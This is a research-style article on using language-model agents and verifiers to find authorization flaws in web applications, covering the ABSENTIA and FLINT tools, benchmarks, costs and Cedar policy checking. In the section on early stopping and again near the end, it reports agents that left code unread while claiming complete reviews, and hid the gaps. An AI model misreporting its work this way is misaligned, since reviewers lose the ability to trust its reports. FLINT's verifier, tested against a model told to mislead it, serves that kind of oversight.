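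- **OpenAI.** According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the product scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These totals cover all kinds of flaw, and they don't show how many flaws the product missed.
- **GitHub.** Its count of more than 80 reported flaws includes many authorization bypasses, but a count of discoveries can't give recall.
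- **Independent researchers.** Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested IRIS and four other specialized tools, two general agents and four traditional analyzers on 265 known flaws. The flaws belonged to eight classes, and none of the eight concerned authorization.

In the independent test, the general agents, Codex and Claude Code, had higher recall than the specialized hybrids. False alarms were a problem for nearly every tool. Of 6,442 warnings that the researchers sampled from current projects, 5,896 were false. The most common cause, which accounted for 3,734 of the false warnings, was misclassifying a point in the program, for example by treating a harmless function as a sink. Cost was also a problem, since one specialized tool used up to $1,247.66 of model time on a single project.

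## Does it help to make the model read every endpoint?

Semgrep's audit left open whether the models missed simple IDORs because they failed to recognize them or because they stopped searching too early. In October 2026, Duarte and colleagues tested a way to prevent early stopping. Their tool, ABSENTIA, maps an application's endpoints and has an agent examine each one separately. It found 19 of 30 published flaws, while an agent that ran on the same model but chose what to read found 3.

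### Building a map of the endpoints

Applications declare their endpoints in many different ways. Instead of relying on built-in rules for each framework, ABSENTIA has agents write search patterns for the application in front of them:

1. **Profile the application.** An agent identifies the web framework, the database library and the login library.
2. **Write the patterns.** Two agents separately read the files that declare and serve endpoints. Each records which expressions mark an endpoint, a value from the request, a database query or the current user, and which files to search for them. ABSENTIA combines the two sets of patterns.
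3. **Search the code.** A program looks for the patterns by fixed rules and turns the matches into a map, which links each endpoint to the code behind it.
4. **Complete the entries.** A further pass reads the code around each declaration to determine the endpoint's address and the kind of request it serves. If one declaration serves both reading and deleting, the map gets two entries.

The table shows the expressions the agents found in Indico (the conference program with the faulty `can_be_modified` check) and those they might find in the billing service.

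| What the pattern marks | Indico | Billing service |
|---|---|---|
| An endpoint | `_bp.add_url_rule` | `route(...)` |
| A value from the request | `request.view_args` | `request.args` |
| A database query | `db.session` | `db.execute` |
| The current user | `session.user` | `require_login` |

A program selects code by matching patterns and a model judges it, as in Semgrep's product, so no agent examines an endpoint that the patterns miss.

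### Looking for a request that breaks the rule

An agent then receives one entry from the map. It reads the function that serves the endpoint and follows its calls into other files as far as necessary, so it can find a guard in a service or a database class. Suppose that the invoice endpoint is `member_only`. The agent works in three steps:

1. **State what the endpoint must guarantee.** Only members of the organization that owns an invoice may read it.
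2. **Find the code that enforces the guarantee.** The line `caller.belongs_to(org_id)` tests membership of the organization in the address. No line compares that organization with the invoice's.
3. **Describe a request that violates the guarantee.** Ben, who belongs only to organization 40, requests `/orgs/40/invoices/7301` and receives an invoice of organization 12.

The agent has found such a request, so it reports a flaw. The report must include the guarantee, the relevant lines of code, the request, its preconditions (here, an account and the invoice number) and its effect. For `both_checks`, the agent should find no such request.

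The third step makes the agent less likely to accept a check just because it looks right. But ABSENTIA never runs the application, so the request remains a prediction about what the code would do. The agent also has to guess the policy in the first step. If it requires only that the reader belong to an organization, `member_only` meets that guarantee and the flaw goes unreported. A guarantee that is too strict causes a false alarm.

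Some flaws involve two endpoints. For example, one endpoint might let callers store a file under any name they choose, and another might serve stored files without checking what they contain. ABSENTIA's agents record such behavior even when it breaks no guarantee, and another agent later examines pairs of endpoints that share code. The tool reported 42 such combinations across the benchmark. None of the 30 published flaws requires a combination, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many combinations the tool misses.

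### BAC-BENCH

Duarte and colleagues built a benchmark called BAC-BENCH from 30 published advisories about authorization flaws in 25 open-source repositories. Each entry pairs the vulnerable version of the code with the commit, or recorded code change, that fixed it. A security researcher checked every entry against the advisory and the fix. (*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can repair a different set of flaws, which has the similar name BAC-bench.)

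Of the 30 flaws, 15 are CWE-639, ten are CWE-862, and five belong to related classes. Eighteen are in Python, nine in TypeScript and three in JavaScript. The applications are fairly large, with a median of 220 endpoints and a range from 17 to 999.

A report has to pass two tests to count as a detection. First, a program checks whether the report concerns a file or endpoint involved in the flaw. Then a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges whether the report matches a description of the flaw. The model is not given the source code or the name of the tool. One of the researchers repeated 85 of these judgments without seeing the model's answers and agreed with 81 of them, so the matching is probably reliable.

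ABSENTIA runs on MiniMax-M2.5, whose weights anyone can download, so a company can keep its code on its own machines. The model is unlikely to have memorized many of the answers. All 30 advisories appeared between July 2025 and June 2026, and MiniMax gives June 2025 as the end of the training data for this family of models, although not for M2.5 specifically. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks*, so the model can't have read the 16 advisories that came out in March or later. It may still have known the applications themselves, and that familiarity made flaws easier to find in the AnonVul experiment.

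### What the map and the guarantees each contributed

Duarte and colleagues tested three setups with the same model. The second gave each agent one endpoint from the map but asked only for a type of weakness and a reason. The third was the full method, with the guarantee and the violating request.

| Setup | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per application | Reports that a second model confirmed |
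|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One endpoint at a time | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One endpoint at a time, with guarantees | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the gain in recall comes from reading one endpoint at a time. The gain is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 30 flaws. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 46% to 78% for the full method and about 4% to 26% for the undirected agent.

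ABSENTIA made 13 times as many reports as the undirected agent, but it didn't gain recall simply by reporting almost everything. It found 19 flaws and stopped reporting 17 of them after the fix, so it distinguished the vulnerable version from the fixed one in 17 of the 30 pairs. The undirected agent did so for all three flaws it found, while CodeQL and Semgrep did so in none of the pairs.

The comparison doesn't control for computing, because ABSENTIA starts a new agent for every endpoint, whereas the undirected agent ran once per application. If Duarte and colleagues had rerun the undirected agent until it had used as much computing as ABSENTIA, it would probably have found only a few more flaws, because when Semgrep repeated an undirected prompt, the runs eventually returned the same findings.

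### Why the undirected agent stopped early

The undirected agent could take up to 200 steps per application but used only 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it signaled that it was finished, and in the other six it filled its context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. A higher step limit would therefore have made little difference.

Newer models also stop early. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window, but the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in more than half of those runs they claimed to have reviewed everything. They reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only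 1.8% when they had not.

These results suggest that models miss many flaws because they never read the relevant code. They also show why a program should keep the list of endpoints, since an agent's claim that it reviewed the whole application is weak evidence that it did.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found a similar effect for ordinary software bugs. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 repositories fixed over 18 months, and asked models to find them in the older code. One session per repository was compared with 740 separate sessions, each responsible for a small group of files:

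| Method | Claude Sonnet 5: recall | Claude Sonnet 5: precision | GPT-5.6 Luna: recall | GPT-5.6 Luna: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | 0.6% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 32.3% |
| Separate sessions, short prompt | 5.3% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Separate sessions, detailed prompt and added context | 7.9% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

As with ABSENTIA, most of the gain came from dividing up the code, and precision fell. But precision here counts only bugs that the maintainers later fixed. A panel of models checked a sample of the other reports and confirmed 84% as real bugs.

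### Did stating guarantees remove the right reports?

Asking the agents to state guarantees reduced the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77, with no loss of recall on the published flaws. The reduction is useful only if most of the 42 discarded reports were wrong, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Nobody knows which endpoints in these applications are safe, so Duarte and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, check random samples of the reports against the code. It confirmed 40.5% of the reports without guarantees and 50.8% of those with them. One of the researchers then reviewed 100 of its decisions without seeing its answers. For the 73 reports that both of them treated as claims about authorization, they reached the same verdict in 85% of cases but disagreed about whether the guarantees had helped:

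| Reports confirmed, out of the 73 | Without guarantees | With guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| By the model | 43% | 50% |
| By the human reviewer | 43% | 42% |

By the model's rates in the full test, about 48 of an application's 119 reports were real without the guarantees, and about 39 of 77 were real with them. The guarantees would then have removed 33 false reports and 9 real ones. By the reviewer's rates, they would have removed about 23 false reports and 19 real ones, which is little better than discarding reports at random. These are rough calculations from averages.

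The reviewer's sample is too small to settle the question. With 73 reports split between two setups, chance could easily hide or create a difference of ten percentage points. Duarte and colleagues accept that the sample doesn't confirm the gain. The number of reports certainly fell, but the remaining ones may not be more accurate.

### Where the 11 missed flaws were lost

ABSENTIA missed eleven flaws, three of them because the endpoint was not on its map. It missed the other eight even though an agent had the right endpoint to read.

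The three missing endpoints came from different frameworks, and Duarte and colleagues found no common cause. When they reran the mapping with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, it still missed all three. Flask and several other frameworks can print an application's registered endpoints, so teams can partly guard against such omissions by comparing that list with the map.

Given the 27 flawed endpoints on the map, the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reported 22 of the flaws and MiniMax-M2.5 reported 19. Claude found four that MiniMax missed, and missed one that MiniMax found. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by as much, so this is weak evidence that a better model improves recall.

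The evidence that a better model reduces false alarms is stronger, but it comes from tests on injection flaws, where the OWASP Benchmark labels the safe cases. When ABSENTIA ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 14% of the safe Python cases instead of 42% and caught 95% of the vulnerable ones instead of 85%, at 6.2 times the cost. False alarms about authorization may fall too, but Duarte and colleagues didn't measure this.

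### Do stronger models still need the map?

MiniMax-M2.5 was an older model when the study appeared, and stronger models find more without direction. In Semgrep's August tests, Claude Opus 5 found 38% to 59% of the known IDORs with only basic tools and a detailed prompt, while the undirected agent on BAC-BENCH found 10%. The two tests used different applications, but a team using a current model would probably see a smaller gain than the study's increase from 3 flaws to 18.

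In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested whether better instructions help strong models as much as weak ones. They ran four models on a production TypeScript application, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed prompt and a map of which functions call which. They scored each model on the real flaws it found, weighted by severity. The score rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, the smallest model, but by only 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest.

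This suggests that ABSENTIA's detailed procedure for each endpoint may matter less as models improve. The test doesn't show whether the same is true of the map, because both versions told the model which files to examine. Dividing up the code still helped a lot in the tests by Paina and colleagues, which used newer models, though Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were not the strongest available. No study has compared directed and undirected reading for authorization flaws on the strongest current models.

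Once an agent has the right endpoint, recognizing a sound guard may be harder than recognizing a flaw. Yang and colleagues directed two coding agents to endpoints with known flaws. The agents flagged 91.9% and 97.1% of the vulnerable versions, but also 12.3% and 22.9% of the repaired ones. Most endpoints in a full application are sound, so false alarm rates like these would produce many false reports.

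### How much the results vary between runs

Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight benchmark entries with fewer than 100 endpoints. It found four of the flaws every time and missed two every time. It found one of the remaining two in four runs and the other in three.

A single run therefore found 68% of these flaws on average, and all five runs together found 75%. Running the tool again would help less here than it did with Semgrep's undirected agents, whose findings differed every time. But the larger applications, which make up 22 of the 30 entries, had only one run each. Their results could vary more because the search patterns have more chances to miss something.

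### Cost, and what a team can reuse

A run cost a median of $44 per application, ranging from $2 to $316. Most of this went to the agents that read individual endpoints, at about $0.20 each.

Checking the reports takes much more work. If each one takes 20 minutes, checking all 77 takes about 26 hours, and around half of the reports will be wrong. ABSENTIA gives most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so a reviewer can't use the ratings to decide where to start.

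After a code change, ABSENTIA can keep some of its earlier verdicts. For each endpoint, it records the files the verdict depends on, including any that those files import, and keeps the verdict if none of them has changed. A change to the help page, for example, would not affect the verdict on the invoice endpoint. If the file that defines `belongs_to` changed, ABSENTIA would have to re-examine every endpoint that uses this membership test, because the test may no longer work.

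Duarte and colleagues tested this on all 30 entries by analyzing the repaired version first and then treating the vulnerable version as the next commit. ABSENTIA could reuse a median of 37% of its verdicts. It reused at least 70% in nine cases but none in eight, because in those eight the commit changed a file that most endpoints depend on. It reported 21 of the 30 flaws, compared with 19 in the main test, so reusing verdicts didn't noticeably reduce recall. These commits were all security fixes in reverse, and everyday changes may touch more or fewer shared files.

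## Can a verifier check the model's claim that an access is guarded?

ABSENTIA has a model read every endpoint and decide whether the guards there are adequate. FLINT, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves that decision to a verifier. The model lists what an endpoint reads or changes and quotes the lines that seem to guard it. The verifier tests those lines by fixed rules and treats every listed access as unguarded until a guard passes, so the model can flag an access by itself but can't clear one.

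### What the model has to write down

FLINT first has the model list the application's endpoints and drops any name that doesn't exist in the code. For each endpoint, it collects the function, the guards in its declaration or route registration, and the functions it calls, to a depth of two. If that isn't enough, the model or the verifier can request more.

The model then fills in a form that Yang and colleagues call an authorization certificate. It must copy each line exactly and give its location, and it may not say whether the endpoint is vulnerable. For `both_checks`, the safe version of the invoice endpoint, the certificate might contain these entries:

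| Entry | Line from the code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access: read the invoice that `invoice_id` selects | `invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)` | Accepted as given |
| Claim: permission call about the organization | `if not caller.belongs_to(org_id):` | Counts only if it passes |
| Claim: link from the invoice to the organization | `if invoice.org_id != org_id:` | Counts only if it passes |

FLINT doesn't test the first entry, because a mistaken access can only add a false alarm. A mistaken guard could hide a flaw.

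### Whose value is it?

Taint analysis would only mark `org_id` and `invoice_id` as coming from outside. FLINT traces each value in a quoted line back through assignments, function calls and return values until it determines whose value it is.

| Expression | Origin |
|---|---|
| `caller` | The authenticated caller |
| `org_id` and `invoice_id` | The client |
| `invoice.org_id` | The stored invoice |
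| `"accountant"` | A constant in the code |

This origin tracing also distinguishes between different objects from the same table. If an endpoint checks the caller's latest invoice and then returns invoice 7301, the check doesn't count as a guard for invoice 7301.

The verifier can now test the two claims. The membership test passes because it involves the caller and the organization, and a failure ends the request. The second comparison passes as a link between the invoice and the organization. If the model had called that comparison an owner check, the verifier would have refuted the claim, since neither side is the caller's value. This distinction keeps FLINT from accepting `link_only`, which contains the same comparison.

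Permission functions are harder to judge, because their values alone don't show what they decide. FLINT accepts one if the code passes it the caller and branches on the result, or if its name refers to authorization. A name is weak evidence, but FLINT also requires a function that works by raising an error to contain a way to raise one. The empty `validate_project_access` function in Semgrep's tests should fail this requirement.

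### Computing the authority levels

FLINT tracks how much authority the caller has over each object at each point in the code: NONE, READ, WRITE or FULL. An owner comparison that passes grants FULL. A permission call grants the level that the model assigns to it, but no more than READ if its name or arguments mention only viewing or reading.

A link grants nothing by itself. It passes the caller's authority over the parent object on to the child, so the level for the invoice is the higher of two values:

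authority(invoice) = max(level from checks on the invoice, authority(organization) if a link holds)

The table shows the levels in `both_checks` and in `member_only`, which lacks the comparison.

| After this step | `both_checks`: organization | `both_checks`: invoice | `member_only`: organization | `member_only`: invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | NONE | NONE | NONE | NONE |
| Membership test | READ | NONE | READ | NONE |
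| Loading the invoice | READ | NONE | READ | NONE |
| Comparing the organizations | READ | READ | No such step | No such step |
| Returning the invoice | READ | **READ** | READ | **NONE** |

Returning an invoice requires READ, so FLINT clears the access in `both_checks` and reports the one in `member_only`. In `link_only`, the link holds, but the caller has no authority over the organization, so the caller's authority over the invoice stays at NONE.

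Where two paths through the code meet, FLINT keeps the lower level for each object, because the request may have taken either path. A path that has ended in an error drops out. That is why the level rises after the membership test: only callers who passed it are left. Suppose that a developer adds a preview mode:

```python
if not (caller.belongs_to(org_id) or request.args.get("preview") == "1"):
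    raise Forbidden()
```

A caller can now get past this line through membership or the preview setting. Membership establishes READ, but the preview setting establishes NONE because anyone could add `preview=1` to the address. The merged level is therefore NONE, and FLINT reports the endpoint. If the second condition were `caller.is_admin`, the level would remain READ, because the client can't choose that value. FLINT treats a stored property of the object, such as a flag that marks a document as public, the same way.

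### Cleared accesses, definite findings and leads

Some claims remain undecided, for example when the endpoint passes the invoice to a library function with an uninformative name. FLINT therefore computes the levels twice. The pessimistic calculation uses only the claims that passed. The optimistic one also assumes that the undecided claims are true.

- **Cleared:** the level is high enough even in the pessimistic calculation, and the checks cover every identifier from the client that selects the object.
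- **Definite finding:** the level is too low even in the optimistic calculation.
- **Lead:** the answer depends on a claim that the verifier couldn't decide.

A contradicted guard can also keep a change to an object from being cleared, whatever the levels are.

The model may report a definite finding only because it overlooked a guard. So the verifier fetches code that it found missing and sends the model an objection for each access that it hasn't cleared. The model can cite another guard, describe an attack, argue that the access needs no guard, or identify the code it still lacks. A newly cited guard has to pass the same tests. In the experiments on known flaws, this exchange cleared three repaired endpoints and no vulnerable ones.

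The model's argument that no guard is necessary affects only the report's priority. On one commerce platform, staff with permission to manage customers could use the customer-update function on any user. They could change an administrator's email address, reset the password and take over the account. The model had dismissed this finding, but it was still reported because the permission didn't restrict which user the staff member could edit.

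FLINT also compares endpoints that handle the same type of object. In a Mattermost plugin, deleting or editing a comment required the caller to own it, but restoring a deleted comment did not. The comparison can only add findings, so it never removes one because the same mistake appears throughout the application. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for C and C++ programs that instead discards a suspected flaw if comparable operations in the project share it. This removes many false alarms, but if every invoice endpoint were a copy of `login_only`, the same rule could discard the flaw in all of them.

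### A permission check on an invented record

The flaw in deleting personal access tokens, described in the first section, is a good test of this design. A simplified Python version would look like this:

```python
def delete_token(request, token_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    rules = permissions_for(caller)
    described = {"org": caller.org_id, "owner": caller.id, "id": token_id}
    if not rules.allow("delete", described):
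        raise Forbidden()
    tokens.delete(id=token_id)
```

Yang and colleagues gave their model the endpoint's code and asked it to find authorization flaws. It reported none, and when they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check.

In FLINT, the model's first certificate listed the deletion but no guard, so the verifier reported a finding and raised an objection. The model then cited the permission check as the guard. Origin tracing showed that nothing in `described` came from the stored token, so the verifier refuted that claim and the deletion remained a definite finding.

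Yang and colleagues confirmed the flaw with two ordinary accounts in the same organization. The attacker could not replace the other user's token, because that endpoint first looked for the token among the caller's own. But the attacker could delete it, and it stopped working at once.

The detection depends on one rule, which rejects a permission check on a record built from the caller's own identity. Without that rule, FLINT accepts the model's claim that the deletion is guarded. The verifier is only as reliable as its set of such rules, which Yang and colleagues extended whenever they found a false claim that had passed.

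### What does a cleared access guarantee?

Yang and colleagues outline a proof of a theorem about cleared accesses. If FLINT clears an access, then every path to it in the analyzed code first passes a check that:

- ends the request when it fails, or limits the query to permitted rows;
- tests the caller, or is a permission function that the verifier accepted;
- covers the identifiers from the client that select the object, unless they come from stored data that the caller may already access;
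- grants a high enough level for the operation.

The theorem rests on five assumptions. For the billing service they would mean the following:

| Assumption | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| When FLINT follows a call, it has identified the right function | The application replaces `load_invoice` with another function while running |
| The expression that the model named as the caller is the authenticated user | `caller` holds the account of a support agent's customer |
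| An accepted permission function really decides whether the caller may access the object, at the stated level | `belongs_to` also returns true for people who have left the organization |
| A restricted query or a link to a parent grants the stated level | Every member may see the organization, but only accountants may see its invoices |
| Guards in the endpoint's declaration or registration run before it | The framework skips a guard for some kinds of request |

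The third and fourth assumptions depend on the application's policy. If only accountants may read invoices, `both_checks` is flawed, but FLINT could still clear it because membership of the organization passes through the link. The theorem therefore guarantees that every path has a suitable-looking restriction, but someone still has to know whether it is the one the organization wants.

FLINT tries to narrow this gap by asking the model, three times independently, whether an operation requires a more specific permission than the one the code checks. This check can add a finding but can't clear an access. It added no findings on the 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints, and one on each of two other sets.

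The theorem also doesn't cover accesses that the model didn't list, functions that the program selects by name while running, or links intended to give access to anyone who has them. Within the theorem's scope, the verifier's final rules never accepted a known unguarded access as guarded when given fabricated claims or claims from a model instructed to mislead the verifier.

### The 112 previously unknown flaws

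Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications and found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of them. They confirmed each flaw by attacking a local copy of the application with two accounts of the lowest suitable privilege. Seventy-four of the flaws were in projects with more than 20,000 GitHub stars, including Grafana and the website content manager Strapi.

| What was wrong | Flaws |
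|---|---|
| The check concerned the wrong object | 41 |
| No check | 40 |
| The client could choose whose rights the code checked | 12 |
| A failed check didn't stop the request | 9 |
| The check was too weak for the operation | 5 |
| The check didn't cover every identifier from the client | 4 |
| The client could set the owner of an object | 1 |

Most of these endpoints had some kind of check, so a search for endpoints with no check would have found only 40 of the flaws. In 82 cases the attacker could read data, and in the other 30 they could create, change or delete it. BolaRay and CodeQL's IDOR query don't cover reads, so they would miss most of these flaws even if the code were in a language they support.

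This is the strongest evidence for FLINT because the working attacks show that it finds real flaws in widely used software. They don't show how many flaws it missed, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many findings they examined across the 57 applications to confirm these 112.

### How much does verification add?

The 69 pairs give a better comparison, because each pair contains the same endpoint before and after its repair. Every reviewer in the table used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Claude Code and Codex CLI ran on another company's model.

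| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told which endpoint to review | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI, told which endpoint to review | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, only findings for which the model conceded an attack | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| FLINT's certificates, with plausible claims believed | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
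| The model, auditing FLINT's selection of code directly | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |

(As before, the percentages are averages over 35 repositories. Semgrep separated 1.0% of the pairs.)

The fairest way to measure the verifier's effect is to compare FLINT with a version that accepts the claims in its certificates without checking them. Both start from the same description of the endpoint, and verification raises the share of separated pairs from 38.8% to 62.8%. Unverified certificates barely improve on a direct audit by the model.

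FLINT's gain over a direct audit varies by language. In Java, FLINT separated 15 of 22 pairs and the direct audit separated 4. In JavaScript and TypeScript, each method separated 5 of 13.

The agents had no verifier but did better than FLINT. They could read the whole repository, whereas the direct audit got only the code FLINT selected. Claude Code took a median of 167 seconds per endpoint, while FLINT needed about 36 seconds of model time. Much of the agents' advantage was on repaired endpoints, where FLINT keeps reporting an access if it can't verify the new guard, but an agent can read the guard and judge it sufficient.

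Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agents could detect checks that look right but don't work. They slightly broke real repairs, for example by having a failed check write to a log instead of ending the request. Of 31 such endpoints, FLINT flagged 24, Claude Code 27, Codex CLI 30 and the direct audit 14. The differences between FLINT and the agents could easily be due to chance, but the result still weakens the argument that a model needs a verifier to recognize a misleading guard. Both agents also found the token-deletion flaw, which the same model had missed in the direct audit.

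FLINT looks better when the report must identify the right access. Of 41 endpoints with flaws that Yang and colleagues had discovered, FLINT flagged 33 (28 for the right reason), Claude Code flagged 34 (21 for the right reason), and Codex CLI flagged 40 (23 for the right reason). But an agent got credit only if it named a line within five lines of the abused access, so a useful report that instead pointed to where the check belonged could lose credit. The flaws may also favor FLINT because its own developers found them.

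Cost is a small part of the choice. Claude Code's review cost 0.19 Chinese yuan per endpoint, four to five times as much as FLINT's. Reviewing an application with 220 endpoints would cost about 42 yuan (roughly six US dollars), less than paying a person to check a single report.

FLINT records why it cleared an access, which is its more important advantage. A reviewer can read the quoted guard and decide whether the five assumptions hold. An agent can also explain its verdict, but no program has tested the explanation. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by having an agent read the whole repository and a verifier test the guards it cites.

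### Judging an endpoint is easier than finding it

The agents' results on the pairs don't necessarily contradict the earlier test in which an undirected agent found 3 of 30 flaws, since the tasks differ. Yang and colleagues told the agents exactly which endpoint to examine. An agent that searches a repository must first choose that endpoint from hundreds of others, and it may stop before reaching it.

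Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, show that a flaw can be hard to locate even with a description of it. They gave agents the vulnerable repository and the title and text of a published security advisory, then asked them to find where an attacker's request enters the application and where it does harm, each to within five lines. On the 31 advisories with the longest paths between those two points, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on three (9.68%). FLINT used a newer model from the same family.

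The choice of coding agent also affected the results. With OpenHands, a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on seven of the 31. In more than half of the failures across all nine combinations of agent and model, the agent either found neither relevant file or found at least one but neither of the relevant lines.

Repository size also has a large effect. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 tasks covering many kinds of vulnerability. In each task, the model received a general description of a weakness and had to name the affected files. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of the named files and is 1 when the list is exactly right. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.229. The average over all models fell from 0.598 in repositories under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 in those over 10 megabytes.

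GPT-5.5 also still tended to report files as flawed once the developers had repaired the flaw. At its highest reasoning setting, it correctly reported nothing in only 27.9% of the repaired repositories. The other reports may not all be false, since some of the files could contain other flaws of the same kind. The test also limited each model to 15 commands, and stronger models have appeared since. Current agents would probably do better with more commands, especially in the large repositories.

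Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. On the pairs, any finding inside the endpoint counts, but the search benchmarks require particular files or lines. Ji and colleagues also gave agents the entry point in a further test on the same 31 hard advisories, and Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash still located only 16.28% of the harmful operations to within five lines. So a harmful operation can be hard to find even from a known starting point when the path through the code is long. With missing authorization, the unguarded access may be easier to find because it is often only a few calls from the endpoint.

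Teams can avoid most of the search by listing the endpoints first and starting a separate review for each. Telling an agent to divide up the work is less reliable. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents increased coverage, but in a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agents still hid the gap or claimed the review was complete.

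Even then, there would be many false alarms. In the example from the first section, 10 of an application's 200 endpoints have a flaw. At its rates on the pairs, Claude Code would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 23 of the 190 sound endpoints, so fewer than a third of its reports would be right. Yang and colleagues didn't run the agents on every endpoint of an application, so the actual share could be quite different.

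### What happens on whole applications

FLINT's results changed considerably when Yang and colleagues applied it to five whole applications with 786 request handlers. It cleared 335 handlers (42.6%) and reported a definite finding on 385 (49.0%). Checking those 385 reports at 20 minutes each would take about 128 hours.

FLINT sorts the findings to make this manageable. It put 42 handlers in its top group, which would take about 14 hours to check. Yang and colleagues read the 24 reports for which the model had conceded an attack:

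| Their judgment | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real or plausible flaw | 8 |
| Real but of low impact | 7 |
| Not a flaw | 9 |

The applications had five known vulnerabilities. FLINT reported all five, but a team that read only the top group would have found three of them.

Many of the lower-priority reports involved public data. The model had classified 156 handlers as needing no guard, and 111 of those belonged to one application with many public endpoints. FLINT reports such endpoints anyway, because the model's classification can't clear them. A team can't discard the lower-priority reports, since the commerce platform's account-takeover flaw was among them. With verification, the people who read the reports have to decide which data is meant to be public, instead of leaving that to the model.

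### Accesses that the model never lists

FLINT's rules protect against guards that the model invents, but they can't check an access that the model leaves out. Suppose an endpoint updates an invoice with every field the client sends. The client could include `org_id` and move the invoice to another organization. If the model lists the update but overlooks the change of owner, the verifier can clear the update and leave this flaw unreported.

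In the experiments, FLINT missed five of 43 known flaws in the protection of individual objects, two of them because the certificate omitted the relevant access. It also missed three of the deliberately broken repairs because the model had listed no accesses.

Yang and colleagues estimate part of this risk with a check that uses no model. Among the 335 cleared handlers, they found 10 (3%) that called code outside FLINT's selection and might access data there. FLINT now marks such cases as leads. The check can't find an access that the model missed in code it was given, so 3% isn't the full rate of omissions.

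### Would it work as well with another model or on new code?

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model. The share of separated pairs fell from 62.8% with the smaller model to 29.6%, which is below the smaller model's result in a direct audit. The larger model listed no access in 22 of 141 certificates, compared with 6 for the smaller one, and it claimed fewer guards. The researchers had developed the prompts on the smaller model, which may explain much of the drop. A team that changes models would have to test the whole pipeline again and probably rewrite the prompts.

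Results also varied between runs of the same model. A second set of certificates again flagged 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions, but flagged 34 repaired versions instead of 21. The verifier always gives the same answer for the same certificate, so the variation came from the certificates the model wrote.

A more serious limit is that Yang and colleagues developed FLINT while running it on their evaluation sets. Whenever it crashed, failed to read some code or missed a flow of data, they wrote a general rule to handle the problem. None of the rules names a particular application or framework, but the rules still reflect the code in those sets. The 62.8% is therefore probably too high for applications that FLINT's developers have never seen. The agents had no such advantage, which makes their lead on the pairs more convincing.

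## Can the access policy be written down and checked?

The tools described so far work out an application's policy from its code, names or database tables. A team can instead write the policy in a language designed for this, such as Cedar, and use a program to answer questions about it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Cedar in its own products and has released it as open source. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the language's design.

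A written policy leaves three separate questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Intent: does the policy match what people meant? | The people responsible for the data |
| Consistency: do the rules, taken together, meet a stated requirement? | A solver |
| Enforcement: does every endpoint apply the policy? | Analysis or tests of the application |

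### An invoice policy in Cedar

A Cedar schema lists the types of object and the operations on them. For the billing service it could look like this:

```
entity Organization;
entity User in [Organization];
entity Invoice { org: Organization };
action ReadInvoice appliesTo {
  principal: [User], resource: [Invoice],
  context: { org: Organization }
};
```

The principal is the caller and the resource is the invoice. The context holds other facts about the request, in this case the organization named in the address. The policy needs only one rule:

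```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ReadInvoice", resource)
when { principal in resource.org };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. If no `permit` rule matches, Cedar denies the request.

Suppose that a developer writes `principal in context.org` instead, which is the same mistake as in `member_only`.

### Can an outsider ever read an invoice?

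A solver can answer this question for all users and invoices, while tests can try only a few. Cedar's symbolic compiler translates the policy into a logical formula, and a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Let *M*(*u*) be the set of organizations that user *u* belongs to, org(*i*) the organization that owns invoice *i*, and *a* the organization in the address. An outsider can read an invoice if some choice of values satisfies this formula:

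allowed(*u*, *i*, *a*) ∧ org(*i*) ∉ *M*(*u*)

| Condition in the rule | Formula for the solver | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `principal in resource.org` | org(*i*) ∈ *M*(*u*) ∧ org(*i*) ∉ *M*(*u*) | No solution, so no outsider can read an invoice |
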